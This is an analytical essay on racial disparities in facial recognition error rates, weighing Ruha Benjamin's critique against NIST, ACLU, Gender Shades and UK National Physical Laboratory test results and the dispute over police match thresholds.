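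"Recognised poorly" can mean that software misses a true match or that it makes a false one. The dark film, the stalled webcam and the white mask are all failures to register a face, and the police equivalent is a missed match. Innocent people, however, become suspects through false matches. A program could often make one of these errors and rarely the other, so Benjamin's photographic history doesn't by itself support her conclusion about policing. The gap in false matches that Grother and colleagues measured supports it better.

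Benjamin also describes police departments all over the country using live facial recognition to compare faces with "hot lists" in real time. However, an American detective is more likely to search a gallery with a still image after a crime.

In EdSurge's interview *The New Jim Code?* (2019), Benjamin names training data as one of the main channels of inequity. Her book cites a 2012 study in which an algorithm trained only on Black faces or only on white faces did better on the race it was trained on. It also reports that algorithms from China, Japan and South Korea recognised East Asian faces better than white ones, while algorithms from France, Germany and the United States did the reverse. Benjamin concludes that the design team, the test photographs and the wider population of users all influence recognition, "though not in any straightforward sense".

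That qualification is right. The finding about countries can't separate the effect of the engineers from the effect of their data, because a team in Seoul probably has both Korean engineers and many Korean photographs. The 2012 study is better evidence about the effect of data, since the researchers varied the training faces directly.

Benjamin also doubts that hiring alone would solve the problem. She describes a member of Apple's Siri team who asked about supporting African American English. His boss replied that Apple products were for "the premium market". A Black engineer might have asked the same question and got the same answer. This makes her account of technology teams more convincing than Nkonde's suggestion that software reflects its creators' perspective. It also weakens the joke about Malcolm Ten Boulevard, because a Black engineer might have noticed the error but lacked the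 authority to fix it.

The same chapter shows how apparent objectivity can affect an investigation. In 2016 ABC's *20/20* broadcast a picture of a murder suspect in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, that Parabon NanoLabs had generated from DNA, a service for which it charged $3,600. The company reported 85.7 percent confidence in the suspect's skin shade and 93.8 percent in his eye colour. It had no information about his age or weight, so it drew him at its default settings, 25 years old with a body mass index of 22.

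The result was a generic young Latino man with precise-looking numbers attached. Benjamin argues that bias becomes harder to challenge when it comes with a scientific label. The example makes this plausible, because a detective might well read the percentages as a measure of confidence in the whole face. Benjamin does not report how the police or the public responded to the image.

### The dispute over inclusion

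Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League to work for what she calls "full spectrum inclusion", meaning systems that work for everyone. She asks what will happen to innocent people if police go on using systems that nobody has improved. On this view, a higher error rate for Black people is a defect that harms them, and waiting for larger social change leaves them exposed to that harm.

The programmer and organiser Nabil Hassein takes the other side in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017). Hassein supports the League's goals in the abstract but asks who would benefit if machines could reliably identify Black people. Hassein, a police and prison abolitionist, expects the state to control the uses that matter most. In Baltimore, police used facial recognition to identify people who took part in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death. The software worked, and the objection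 is to police using it. Hassein would ban police from using the technology, and thinks that staying hard to recognise could meanwhile bring "some temporary advantages".

Those advantages depend on the type of error. A program that fails to detect a protester's face or misses the true match protects the protester, but one that makes too many false matches gives innocent people no protection and may send police to their doors. Hassein was writing mainly about failures of detection, where the argument is strong. Refusing to improve the software protects people from false matches only if police also stop using it.

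Other critics object to how companies pursue inclusion. According to MediaJustice's *Google reportedly targeted people with dark skin to improve facial recognition*, the activist Malkia Cyril said after Google's collection of scans from dark-skinned people became public that the goal should not be to improve "this extremely invasive system". The AI Now Institute links the episode to "predatory inclusion", Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's term for supposedly inclusive programmes that do marginalised people more harm than good.

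Benjamin tends to agree with Hassein. She calls inclusion and accuracy worthy goals in the abstract, then asks what it means to be easier to identify in an unjust society. Her example is an agreement between Zimbabwe's government and a Chinese company. The company would get photographs of millions of Zimbabweans' faces, which would help its software tell ethnic groups apart, and the government would get technology for its police and other agencies. The people in the photographs would have no rights over the data or the systems built with it. Benjamin adds that Zimbabwe is helping Chinese officials get better at criminalising Black people. That is a reasonable fear, but she offers no case of it happening.

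A more systematic argument comes from Bacchini and Lorusso (2019), in *Race, again*. These two scholars identify five ways in which police facial recognition can widen racial disparities:

- Police databases contain a disproportionate number of Black people.
- Low contrast may make facial features harder to pick out on darker skin.
- Developers train and test their programs mostly on white faces.
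- Companies and police forces do not regularly check for racial differences in error.
- Human reviewers often lack training and may examine a match less sceptically when the face is Black.

Unequal representation in databases would lead to unequal identification even if the software made no mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people commit the same offence, and that the database contains 60 percent of the Black offenders and 20 percent of the white ones. The software would correctly identify 600 Black offenders and 200 white ones, leaving 400 Black and 800 white offenders unidentified. Bacchini and Lorusso count this as racial discrimination, although they allow that one could describe it as a privilege for white offenders instead of a penalty for Black ones.

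They also argue, less convincingly, that facial recognition ties people's identity to their bodies, leads Black people to identify more rigidly as Black, and so damages their health through stress and resignation. The studies they cite are about discrimination, stress and racial identity in general, and don't measure the effect of facial recognition on health.

Bacchini and Lorusso recommend training data that represents all races, regular tests for racial differences in error, training for reviewers, and frequent removal of mugshots that police should not keep. They also begin by granting that the technology has real benefits and gives officers important help in protecting the public.

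The case for police use builds on that concession. A search can produce a name when a victim has only a blurry picture of a stranger. Without the software, detectives rely on witnesses, tips and their own memory for faces, and people are generally worse at recognising faces of another race. Software with a small racial gap in accuracy could therefore be fairer than the people it assists. Black victims of crime also have an interest in software that finds the right person, and a program that often misses Black offenders would fail many of those victims.

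This is a strong argument for comparing software with human identification, which Benjamin never does. But it depends on software replacing human error. If a witness or detective merely confirms whatever face the computer suggests, the software adds its errors to the human ones. The argument also has little relevance for someone like Hassein, who objects to correct identifications of protesters.

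Much of the dispute depends on whether a ban is achievable. A ban that stopped police from using facial recognition would remove the need to collect more photos of Black people to improve the software. But if police will keep using it anyway, leaving a high false match rate uncorrected puts innocent people at risk. A city could reasonably restrict what police search for and require equal accuracy in the searches it still allows.

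### Objections to Benjamin's account

The Nation finds that the book's many secondary sources can make it feel "more like a literature review than a focused thesis". Benjamin told the Data & Society audience that some readers call the book "all over the place". She replied that she wanted to connect technologies people normally keep apart, and that sorting them into neat categories was not a priority.

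However, the New Jim Code is so broad a concept that it is difficult to disprove. AAIHS writes, as praise, that any reader would be hard-pressed to claim that it does not affect them. Coded exposure is especially hard to disprove, because software that fails on Black faces confirms it, and software that works well on them can also confirm it by making surveillance more effective.

Benjamin could answer that researchers can measure accuracy and surveillance separately. If software made equally few errors for every group, and police stored and searched faces from each group at similar rates, her account of policing would be wrong.

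Her talk also includes a testable example of the theory. Obermeyer and colleagues examined a health care algorithm that did not use race and predicted patients' needs from their past costs. They found that Black patients incurred lower costs, for reasons that included racism, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Predictions based on need would have more than doubled the number of Black patients receiving extra help. The researchers worked with the company on a correction.

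A second objection is that the software's makers did not intend to discriminate. The linguist John McWhorter, quoted in The Nation, dismissed the idea of discriminatory design by pointing out that nobody at Google "giggled while intentionally programming its software to mislabel black people". He meant the photo software that tagged two Black friends as gorillas in 2015. If racism means ill will, calling the software racist falsely accuses its makers.

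Benjamin says she judges technologies by their outcomes, whatever their designers believed. Hopkins, reviewing her book *Race After Technology*, quotes her view that a "lack of intention" to harm is no excuse. In the talk, she says she first tried to leave intention out, until a colleague, Tamara Nopper, objected that nobody designs anything without intending something. Benjamin now looks for intentions other than harm, such as maximising profit, that can have racist effects.

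That answers McWhorter on whether the harm matters. But Benjamin's term, like Nkonde's, covers both carelessness and deliberate targeting, which need different remedies.

The age of her evidence is a more damaging problem. The study of training data dates from 2012, and she describes NTech Lab's program as the world's best at 73.3 percent accuracy on a million faces. Developers have since made far more accurate software, so her statement that Black people are the "least recognizable figures" to such programs may no longer be true of the best ones.

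Better overall accuracy does not guarantee a smaller racial ratio. If false matches fall from 50 per billion comparisons to 5 for one group, and from 10 to 1 for another, both groups have fewer false matches, but the ratio is still five to one. Larger galleries can also offset some of the improvement, since they contain more strangers who score highly. The argument about surveillance grows stronger as the software improves, because police have more reason to use a tool that works.

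Dancy and Saucier (2021), in *AI and Blackness*, go further and argue that removing bias from a system can leave a deeper anti-Blackness untouched. They examined ConceptNet, a network of associations between words, after its developers tried to reduce racial and gender bias. The term "black man" was still more closely related to words for something subhuman than comparable terms were.

The test is suggestive but limited. ConceptNet had only 6 connections for "black man", compared with 41 for "white man" and none for "black woman", so sparse data may explain some of the pattern. The test also involved words, so it is not direct evidence about faces.

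### Four claims to test

Nkonde and Benjamin make historical and moral arguments that error rates cannot prove or refute. Four narrower claims, some stated in their work and some inferred from it, can be tested.

1. **Design makes errors fall more on Black people.** Both authors believe this. Researchers can test it by running the same software on comparable photographs of different groups and counting false matches and missed matches separately. A gap alone would not show that design caused it, because lighting and image quality may also differ. Equal error rates in the products police actually use would count against the claim.

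2. **Galleries and cameras carry past policing forward.** Benjamin describes an audit of California's gang database in which 87 percent of the people listed were Black or Latino. Some entries were babies under the age of one, and some records were not due for removal for more than 100 years. If face galleries work similarly, one made of mugshots should be much more racially skewed than one made of driver's licence photographs, and cameras should be concentrated in Black neighbourhoods even after allowing for crime.

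3. **Apparent objectivity protects errors from challenge.** Benjamin's talk mentions a Michigan system that accused up to 40,000 people of unemployment fraud and was wrong 93 percent of the time. People eventually sued, so the protection was not complete. For facial recognition, the test is whether reviewers, witnesses and detectives accept a wrong face more readily when they know a computer chose it, and whether they skip checks they would otherwise make.

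4. **Technical repair can leave the harm in place or extend it.** One example would be enough to prove that this can happen, so the useful question is how often it does. The health care algorithm suggests that a repair can sometimes remove a large part of the harm. In policing, the claim predicts that more accurate software will lead to more searches and more surveillance of Black people, without a matching fall in wrongful arrests.

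## Error rates measured by skin tone and race

Nkonde and Benjamin both say that face software's errors fall more heavily on Black people. Researchers have tested that claim more thoroughly than any other in the debate, but they did not all measure the same thing. *Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known test, covered gender classification. The ACLU and NIST tested matching, using products and prototypes that a given police force may not have. Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), tested the exact software version that police across the country were using.

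### Gender Shades and its re-audit

Buolamwini and Gebru assembled their own set of photographs because the collections researchers normally used contained mostly light-skinned faces. They collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They graded each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types by how it reacts to sunlight, and counted the three palest types as lighter and the rest as darker. Then they had products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classify each face as male or female.

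In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Product | Error on lighter-skinned men, 2018 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error on darker-skinned women, re-audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
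| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

Face++ did marginally better on darker-skinned men (0.7 percent) than on lighter-skinned men, so dark skin alone can't explain its failures on darker-skinned women.

The three companies in the first audit improved their products a great deal within months of its publication. Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had not covered, still did about as badly as the three had at first. This is fairly good evidence that the gap was fixable and that publicity got companies to fix it. It is weaker evidence of how well the new versions worked in general, because the companies may have tuned them to photographs they knew about.

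Amazon correctly objected that guessing a person's gender is not the same as recognising the person, but people still confuse the two. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) cites *Gender Shades* as early evidence about facial recognition, while *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) correctly describes it as a test of gender classifiers.

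### Amazon and the members of Congress

In July 2018, the ACLU tested face matching by using Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 public arrest photographs. The software made 28 false matches. By Nkonde's figures, it falsely matched about 10 percent of the members of colour and 4 percent of the others.

With so few errors, chance could have affected the result. If race had made no difference, a gap at least that large against members of colour would turn up a little more than once in 100 such tests. So the gap is probably real, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 5.

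The gallery was also small by police standards. The test produced 28 false matches in 535 searches, a rate of about 5 percent. By the formula for gallery size, the same software at the same setting would return at least one false match in almost nine out of ten searches if the gallery held a million mugshots.

Amazon objected that the ACLU had left the threshold at 80 on Amazon's 100-point scale, while Amazon said it advised police to use at least 95, and later 99. The company ran its version of the test with more than 850,000 faces and a threshold of 99, and reported no false matches. The ACLU replied that 80 was Amazon's default and that nothing stopped a police force from leaving it there.

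The test did not show how Rekognition performs when police follow Amazon's advice to use a strict match threshold, but such a threshold also makes the software miss some true matches. Police did not necessarily follow the advice. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, then Amazon's best-known police customer, told Gizmodo in 2019 that it did not use a threshold.

### The NIST tests of 2019

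In December 2019 NIST published the report by Grother and colleagues on a far larger test of facial recognition itself. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.3 million police, immigration, visa and border photographs of 8.5 million people, according to Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT*.

NIST found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In the good-quality application photographs, people born in Eastern Europe had the lowest rates, well below those for people born in Africa and East Asia. In the American mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, and Black and Asian people also had elevated rates. Women had more false matches than men across algorithms and photograph collections, although sex made less difference than race.

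Even an accurate product could have large gaps in error rates between groups. Benjamin described NTechLab's software as the world's best. In later NIST figures reported in Biometric Update's *NIST plans for further biometrics bias evaluation unveiled in EAB webinar*, one of the company's algorithms falsely matched about 1 in 33,000 pairs of Europeans, 1 in 1,000 pairs of Nigerians and 1 in 500 pairs of Koreans. Grother noted in a talk on the report that some Chinese algorithms instead produced more false matches among Europeans.

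The differences in missed matches were much smaller, often less than threefold, and varied more from one algorithm to another. In the mugshots, the software missed matches more often for Asian people and American Indians than for Black or white people. In the lower-quality border photographs, it tended to miss matches more often for people born in Africa and the Caribbean.

Given a decent mugshot, most algorithms could find another photograph of a Black person about as well as they could for a white person. They were worse at telling different Black people apart than different white people. These results partly contradict Benjamin's description of Black people as the "least recognizable figures" to facial recognition software.

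One-to-many searches are closer to police work. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that NIST searched 1.6 million mugshots from an FBI database and found more false positives for Black women. Not every algorithm had the problem, and the most equitable ones also ranked among the most accurate. The Security Industry Association, the trade body for security companies, emphasizes this finding. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* lists six suppliers whose one-to-many software had "undetectable" differences in false positives, including suppliers to the FBI and US border authorities.

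The association has a commercial interest in defending its products, but the finding is NIST's. It shows that the technology need not be much worse at distinguishing Black faces. A particular police force's system may still be unsafe, because developers send NIST prototypes, while police may keep using an old version for years.

### NIST's results since then

NIST now updates its demographic results continually. For the one-to-one test, it sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000, then compares photos of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* ranks algorithms by the ratio between their error rates for the worst and best groups, among other measures. In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reported that the leading algorithms had changed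 by September 2026 but differences between groups persisted.

The one-to-many test searches 727,975 border photographs of about 350,000 people. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a guide dated December 2025, gives examples of how results vary between products. In one, East Asian women had about 200 times the false positive identification rate of East European women. In another, West African women had about 19 times the rate of East European women. At the better end, no group had more than three times that rate. These examples are illustrations, not a ranking of products, but they show how much a police force's choice of supplier still matters.

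Those ratios depend partly on who is in the gallery, which contains about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 East European women and 10,700 West African women. False matches are usually between people from the same group, so an East Asian woman has more than three times as many likely lookalikes in the gallery as an East European woman. If false matches rise in proportion to group size, adjusting for this reduces the ratio for East Asian women from 200 to about 60.

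For West African women, correcting for the number of people from each group in the gallery raises the ratio instead of lowering it. They had 19 times the rate even though the gallery held fewer than half as many of them to be confused with. With equal numbers, the ratio would be about 50. This effect supports NIST's warning against applying its one-to-many ratios to other galleries.

### Live facial recognition in Britain

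London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police had the National Physical Laboratory (2023) test their facial recognition software, NEC's NeoFace, in three settings: live cameras, searches of stored photographs after a crime, and photographs an officer takes on a phone.

The live results depended on NeoFace's threshold, which ranges from 0 to 1. NPL found no false positives at 0.64 and one at 0.62. At 0.6, the default setting, which the Metropolitan Police used, NPL found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups. At 0.58 and below, Black subjects had significantly more false positives, according to ID Tech Wire. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reported that NPL's Tony Mansfield told members of Parliament the bias appeared at "low and easy thresholds", which he believed police did not use.

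The result shows that a strict threshold makes false matches rare for everyone, which is a substantial benefit whatever the ratio of errors between groups. It does not support ID Tech Wire's conclusion that a threshold of 0.64 completely eliminates the possibility of bias, because a test that produces one error or none has too few errors to compare between groups. The software may still make more errors on Black faces when it scans millions of people instead of a few hundred volunteers.

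In 2024–25, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live facial recognition alerts at the 0.6 threshold were correct, according to POST, Parliament's research office. The ten false alerts amounted to 0.0003 percent of faces scanned. Ten errors are too few to establish a reliable error rate for each ethnic group.

A threshold that is safe for one product can't be assumed safe for another. Essex Police said it would achieve equal false positive rates by setting its threshold "at 0.6 or above". A campaign group pointed out that this number came from NPL's test of NeoFace, while Essex was using Corsight's Apollo 4, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. NPL published an evaluation of the Corsight software in March 2026. By then, Essex had paused its live deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according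 to the data protection regulator ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### The Police National Database

The most informative test for police searches is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the government published in December 2025. It covers FaceVACS-DBScan, software from the German company Cognitec that British police use to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Cognitec had released the tested version in 2020 and updated the software several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

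NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. It built a gallery of about 180,000 images, mainly real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers who were not.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, and it was almost perfect for every group. Results differed between groups in searches for people who were not in the database. The table gives the share of those searches that returned at least one false match, and the share of true matches the software found at each setting.

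| Threshold | True matches found, all groups | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

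At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rates for men and women combined were 5.5 percent for Black subjects, 4.0 percent for Asian subjects and 0.04 percent for white subjects. The rate for Black subjects comes almost entirely from women. Black men had a lower rate than Asian men at every threshold where either group had any false matches, but a higher rate than white men at 0.80 and below. The 5.5 percent figure alone therefore overstates the risk for Black men at 0.80 and understates it for Black women.

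At the strictest setting, 0.90, the racial gap was in how often the software missed true matches. It found 99 percent of them for Asian men but only 83 percent for Black men.

News reports emphasized the ratio between the false match rates for Black and white women at a threshold of 0.80, which is almost 100 to one. There is no serious doubt that the rate was higher for Black women, but the size of the ratio is uncertain. The standard error NPL gives for white subjects is as large as the rate itself, as would be expected if all their false matches came from a single person. One more white volunteer with false matches could have halved the ratio. Öztürk and colleagues point out that any such ratio becomes unstable as the lower rate approaches zero. At 0.75, where white women had enough false matches for a meaningful comparison, the ratio was about 12 to one.

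The ratio would also change in the real gallery, which is about 100 times larger and far less balanced. If its contents matched the national arrest figures that NPL quotes, it would hold about 190,000 photographs of Black women and 2.5 million of white women, compared with 30,000 of each in the test. If false matches arise only within a person's own group, a threshold of 0.80 would produce a false match in about half of searches for Black women and 8 percent of searches for white women. The ratio would fall to about six, but both rates would be much higher than in the test. This estimate is very rough, partly because many people appear in the database more than once and the figure for white women is based on so little data.

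NPL notes that a false match in this kind of search harms the person in the gallery whom the software wrongly returns, not the unknown person in the probe image. Using the same arrest figures for the mix of people police search for, and a threshold of 0.70, NPL estimated that Black women would make up 9 percent of the wrong faces ranked first, though they make up 1 percent of the people arrested. White men would make up 29 percent of those wrong faces, though they make up 69 percent of the people arrested.

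Removing the threshold distributes wrong faces more evenly across the groups, but not equally. In searches spread evenly across the groups, 20 percent of top-ranked wrong faces were Black women and 13 percent were white men. So a candidate list of fixed length returns wrong faces for everybody, but can still put some groups at the top more often. NPL also concludes that the mix of people police search for can affect the outcome more than the software's bias does.

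### The dispute over the threshold

In September 2024, police chiefs learned of the bias shown in NPL's results. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the council reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56 percent to 14 percent.

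British police ran about 21,000 searches of stored photographs a month in 2024. If nearly all of them used the national database, the change meant almost 9,000 fewer searches a month that returned a possible suspect. The council's documents called this a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias.

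On NPL's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.85 would have lost only about 2 percent of the true matches. In practice, the number of searches with a potential match fell by three quarters. Either most of those searches had been returning only wrong faces, or real police images score so much lower than NPL's that the new setting discarded many true matches too. Probably both happened. The forces' complaint is much stronger in the second case, and they could have checked a sample of the lost leads to find out. A count of potential matches can't show how many of the lost leads were good, because a tool that returns more wrong faces also produces more "leads".

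The Home Office and the police council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the police setting returned over 99 percent of true matches. In NPL's results, that is consistent with a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large. The Home Office said the bias arose "in a limited set of circumstances", but if the police setting was near 0.80, those circumstances included ordinary searches for Black women.

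Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024 and received NPL's final report in April 2025, according to a government account in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The public learned of it in December 2025. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard about it only the week before and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Two elected police and crime commissioners, speaking for their association, the APCC, said police had clearly deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

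The Home Office says in its defence that trained operators and investigators check every match before anyone acts on it. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. Wilding and Boffey add that nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match.

The government has also bought a replacement from the French company Idemia. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), reports the software's results on the same photographs. Across a wide range of thresholds, the software found every true match and returned no false ones. Even when NPL lowered the threshold until 5 percent of searches produced a false match, it found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups, only between age groups.

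This is a much better product than the old one, and it lets police avoid the choice they faced in 2024. But only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. Even if 5 percent of Black women had a lookalike in the gallery close enough to cause a false match, a sample of 60 would include none of them about one time in 20. The real gallery also has far more faces, and so more chances for a false match.

### What an overall accuracy figure hides

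The overall accuracy figures for the old Cognitec software did not show how much its false match rate varied by race and sex. The software ranked the right person first 99.9 percent of the time, and at a threshold of 0.80, only 2.7 percent of searches for people absent from the database returned a false match. The false match rate at that threshold was 9.9 percent for Black women and close to zero for white men.

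An average error rate depends on who is in the test. NPL deliberately included similar numbers from each ethnic group. If the searches had followed the national arrest figures, most of the people searched for would have been white men, and the overall rate at 0.80 would have been about 0.55 percent. That is about a fifth of the measured rate, even though the software would have been no more accurate for any group. Black women make up only 1 percent of arrests, so even a very high error rate for them would hardly affect the total.

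Alsayed (2026), in *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness*, makes the same argument using a classifier that was about 75 percent accurate. Its false positive rate ranged from 20 to 35 percent across racial groups, and its false negative rate from 14 to 31 percent. Alsayed does not identify the system, so these figures illustrate how overall accuracy can hide differences between groups but are not evidence about police software.

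Equal error rates across groups can also hide poor accuracy. Öztürk and colleagues tested general-purpose AI models that can compare two faces on request. Some of the worst models looked fair because they made many mistakes on every group. The most accurate models in that study were not always the fairest, unlike the best one-to-many systems in the 2019 NIST test. A buyer therefore needs each group's actual rates for both kinds of error, at the threshold the police will use.

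### Clear photographs and police footage

Nearly all these numbers come from good photographs. NPL's volunteers posed for custody-style photos, phone photos and selfies. The photographers retook official shots that were out of focus, and the test images were sharp, with the whole face visible and about 200 pixels between the eyes. NIST's one-to-many demographic test uses visa-style photographs as probe images. By contrast, a still from a shop's security camera may show a small, blurred face from above.

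NPL warns that scores change with image quality, so police may need different thresholds for different kinds of picture. That makes it hard to apply its table directly to a real search. At a threshold of 0.80, a system that finds 99 percent of true matches among clear photographs may find far fewer among security stills, which gives police a reason to lower the threshold. Lowering it lets in more false matches, and in NPL's test these mostly affected Black and Asian people.

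NIST attributes missed matches largely to bad photography, including underexposure of dark skin, while false matches between similar-looking strangers occur even in pristine pictures. Bad lighting therefore does not fully explain the gap in false matches on clear photographs. It is less certain whether poor images widen that gap. In a more recent talk, Grother raised low image quality as a possible cause of false matches when discussing the use of algorithms outside the conditions they suit.

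Britain's police inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some police users of retrospective facial recognition had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, more than two years after police chiefs first learned of the bias.

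## Why error rates differ between groups, and attempts to close the gap

In its 2019 tests, NIST measured large racial gaps in false matches but did not look for the causes. Researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame have tested several proposed causes one at a time, and *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reviews their work. Their results count against some popular explanations, including the idea that dark skin in itself causes false matches.

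### One threshold, two sets of scores

Some strangers look more alike than others, so their similarity scores vary. A false match occurs when the score for two strangers reaches the threshold. If strangers in one group score slightly higher on average, more pairs in that group will reach it.

Suppose that two photographs of different people get an average score of 0.00 in group A and 0.05 in group B, and that two photographs of the same person average 0.65 in group A and 0.70 in group B. All four sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. These invented numbers give the following error rates.

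| Threshold | False matches per million comparisons, A | Same, B | Missed matches, A | Missed matches, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.372 | 100 | 640 | 0.27% | 0.05% |
| 0.422 | 12 | 100 | 1.1% | 0.27% |
| 0.475 | 1 | 11 | 4.0% | 1.2% |

Group B's average score is only half a standard deviation higher, but at a threshold of 0.372 its false match rate is more than six times as high. This happens because thresholds lie far out in the tail of the curve, where a small shift makes a large proportional difference. A stricter threshold reduces false matches for both groups but increases the ratio between their false match rates. Group B also has fewer missed matches, because its true matches score higher too. Thresholds of 0.372 for A and 0.422 for B would give the two groups identical error rates.

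Real mugshots show much the same pattern. In *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race*, Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues (2019) ran four programs on 53,231 pictures from MORPH, a research collection of American mugshots. All four gave higher similarity scores to Black faces than to white faces, both when two photos showed different people and when they showed the same person. When the same threshold in the practical range was used for both groups, Black people therefore had more false matches and generally fewer missed matches.

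For one of the programs, the researchers found that the average score for two photos of the same person and the average score for photos of two different people were 6.69 standard deviations apart for Black people and 6.59 for white people. By that measure, the program distinguished true matches from strangers at least as well for Black people, and much of their disadvantage came from using the same threshold for both groups. However, the measure compares average scores, and false matches come from unusually high scores between strangers.

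### Training data

A common explanation is that developers train their software mostly on white faces. Benjamin cites the best evidence for this, which is that Western algorithms do better on white faces and East Asian algorithms do better on East Asian faces. According to Krishnapriya and colleagues, Phillips and colleagues found this pattern when they combined several Western algorithms into one and several East Asian algorithms into another.

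*Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (2019) attributes people's difficulty recognising faces of other races to experience, through which they come to rely on the features that best distinguish familiar kinds of face. On this account, an observer who uses suitable features should recognise faces of all races equally well.

The 2012 study by Klare and colleagues that Benjamin cites supports the training-data explanation less than its finding about single-race training suggests. Klare and colleagues tested six programs on mugshots from a Florida sheriff's office. According to *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), every program had more difficulty with Black, female and younger people. Some of these programs do not learn from example faces, so unbalanced training data can't explain their difficulty. Training on a balanced set did not equalise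 accuracy either, as Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) note in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*.

Experiments with modern neural networks have given similar results:

- In *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier* (2020), researchers started with a training set balanced across four racial groups and removed white people from it. Even with none left, the network was more accurate on white faces than on Black ones.
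- *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) compared an even split between four groups with a set in which 30 percent of the faces were African. The uneven set produced smaller differences in accuracy between races, with the same overall accuracy.
- Kolla (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, trained networks on 16 racial mixes. Equal shares alone did not guarantee equal performance, and the quality of the photographs mattered a great deal.

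The first two experiments share a weakness in their test set, Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW). For each racial group, its makers deliberately chose pairs of different people who were hard to tell apart. If the white pairs happened to be easier, or the pictures of white people were better, a network would look biased no matter how its developers had trained it.

Training data can affect which faces a program handles well, but there is little evidence that developers could close the gap by collecting equal numbers of faces from each group.

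### Cameras, light and skin tone

Cameras cause some missed matches. In a test for the US Department of Homeland Security, Cook and colleagues photographed volunteers at eleven kiosks. People with darker skin took longer to process and got lower similarity scores when compared with their own photographs. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) reports that poor capture of darker skin explained Black volunteers' missed matches better than race did, and that the effect varied between cameras. If the disadvantage depends on the camera, skin can't be the whole cause. This agrees with Benjamin's history of film and webcams.

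Lighting has a smaller effect on false matches. Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, measured the brightness of facial skin in 127,319 MORPH mugshots. They found that 62 percent of white men's pictures fell in the best brightness range, compared with 24 percent of Black men's. Pictures of two strangers were more likely to match falsely if both were too dark or both too bright, because such pictures contain less detail.

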